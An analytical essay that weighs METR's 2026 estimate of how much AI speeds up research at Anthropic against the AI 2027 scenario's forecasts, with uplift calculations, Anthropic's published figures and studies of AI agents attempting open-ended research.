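An outside estimate from Epoch AI shows a modest change in coding at OpenAI. Epoch AI used language models to judge how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work judged to need more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

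### The scenario's 1.9 and METR's estimate

METR came closest to measuring the speed of research when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. Staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because a speedup for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If 12 were the true coding uplift, Kokotajlo's formula would put the automated coder four months away.

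METR relied more on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. As of October 2026, the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's index of benchmark scores is for overall AI progress, while the 1.9 in AI 2027 is for algorithms only. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. On that assumption, algorithms improving 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress 1.45 times as fast. METR's uncertain estimate is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in its own figure, or about 0.72. If all of AI's help goes into algorithms, which supply only half of the progress, algorithms must be improving 1 + 0.72/0.5 = 2.4 times as fast.

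| | Overall progress | Overall progress, counting only AI's help | Implied speed of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, end of 2026 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| METR, low end | 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| METR, Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| METR, high end | 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

thezvi described METR's result as several months ahead of AI 2027. The central estimate supports a lead of perhaps two or three months, since the scenario's research speed-up reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026 and three in January 2027. This is a striking change from the AI Futures Project's grading in February, when uplift was the prediction furthest behind schedule. But the low estimates in the table would still put Anthropic behind.

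Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. That fits the objection that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. AI 2027 describes a speed-up at the leading company, so faster progress by a follower is weaker evidence for the scenario.

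Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more but did not establish that it had reached 2x. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR also thought Anthropic had been too cautious in assessing an earlier period. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed they posed little risk of catastrophe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

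Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. METR had more access than any outsider before it, but it still worked from data that Anthropic supplied.

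Like benchmarks, Anthropic's index covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify, which are the tasks AI agents do best. METR therefore warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. It also said that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. But it thought progress could speed up further if AI automated more research tasks.

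### Research without people

AI can speed up research without automating it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. This is consistent with AI 2027, in which people direct the research at the end of 2026, but the scenario's superhuman coder arrives only three months later.

Results from elsewhere suggest that AI still needs a lot of supervision. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of its own research tasks as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. OpenAI reported the underlying success rates itself, but it had little reason to understate them. An agent with such a short horizon can still save researchers a great deal of time if they check its work, but it couldn't run a project of several weeks on its own.

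Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly, without relying on a company's account of its own work, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but in both cases engineering skill, which RE-Bench tests and most of Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps concern, was not enough to produce research that the papers' authors would accept.
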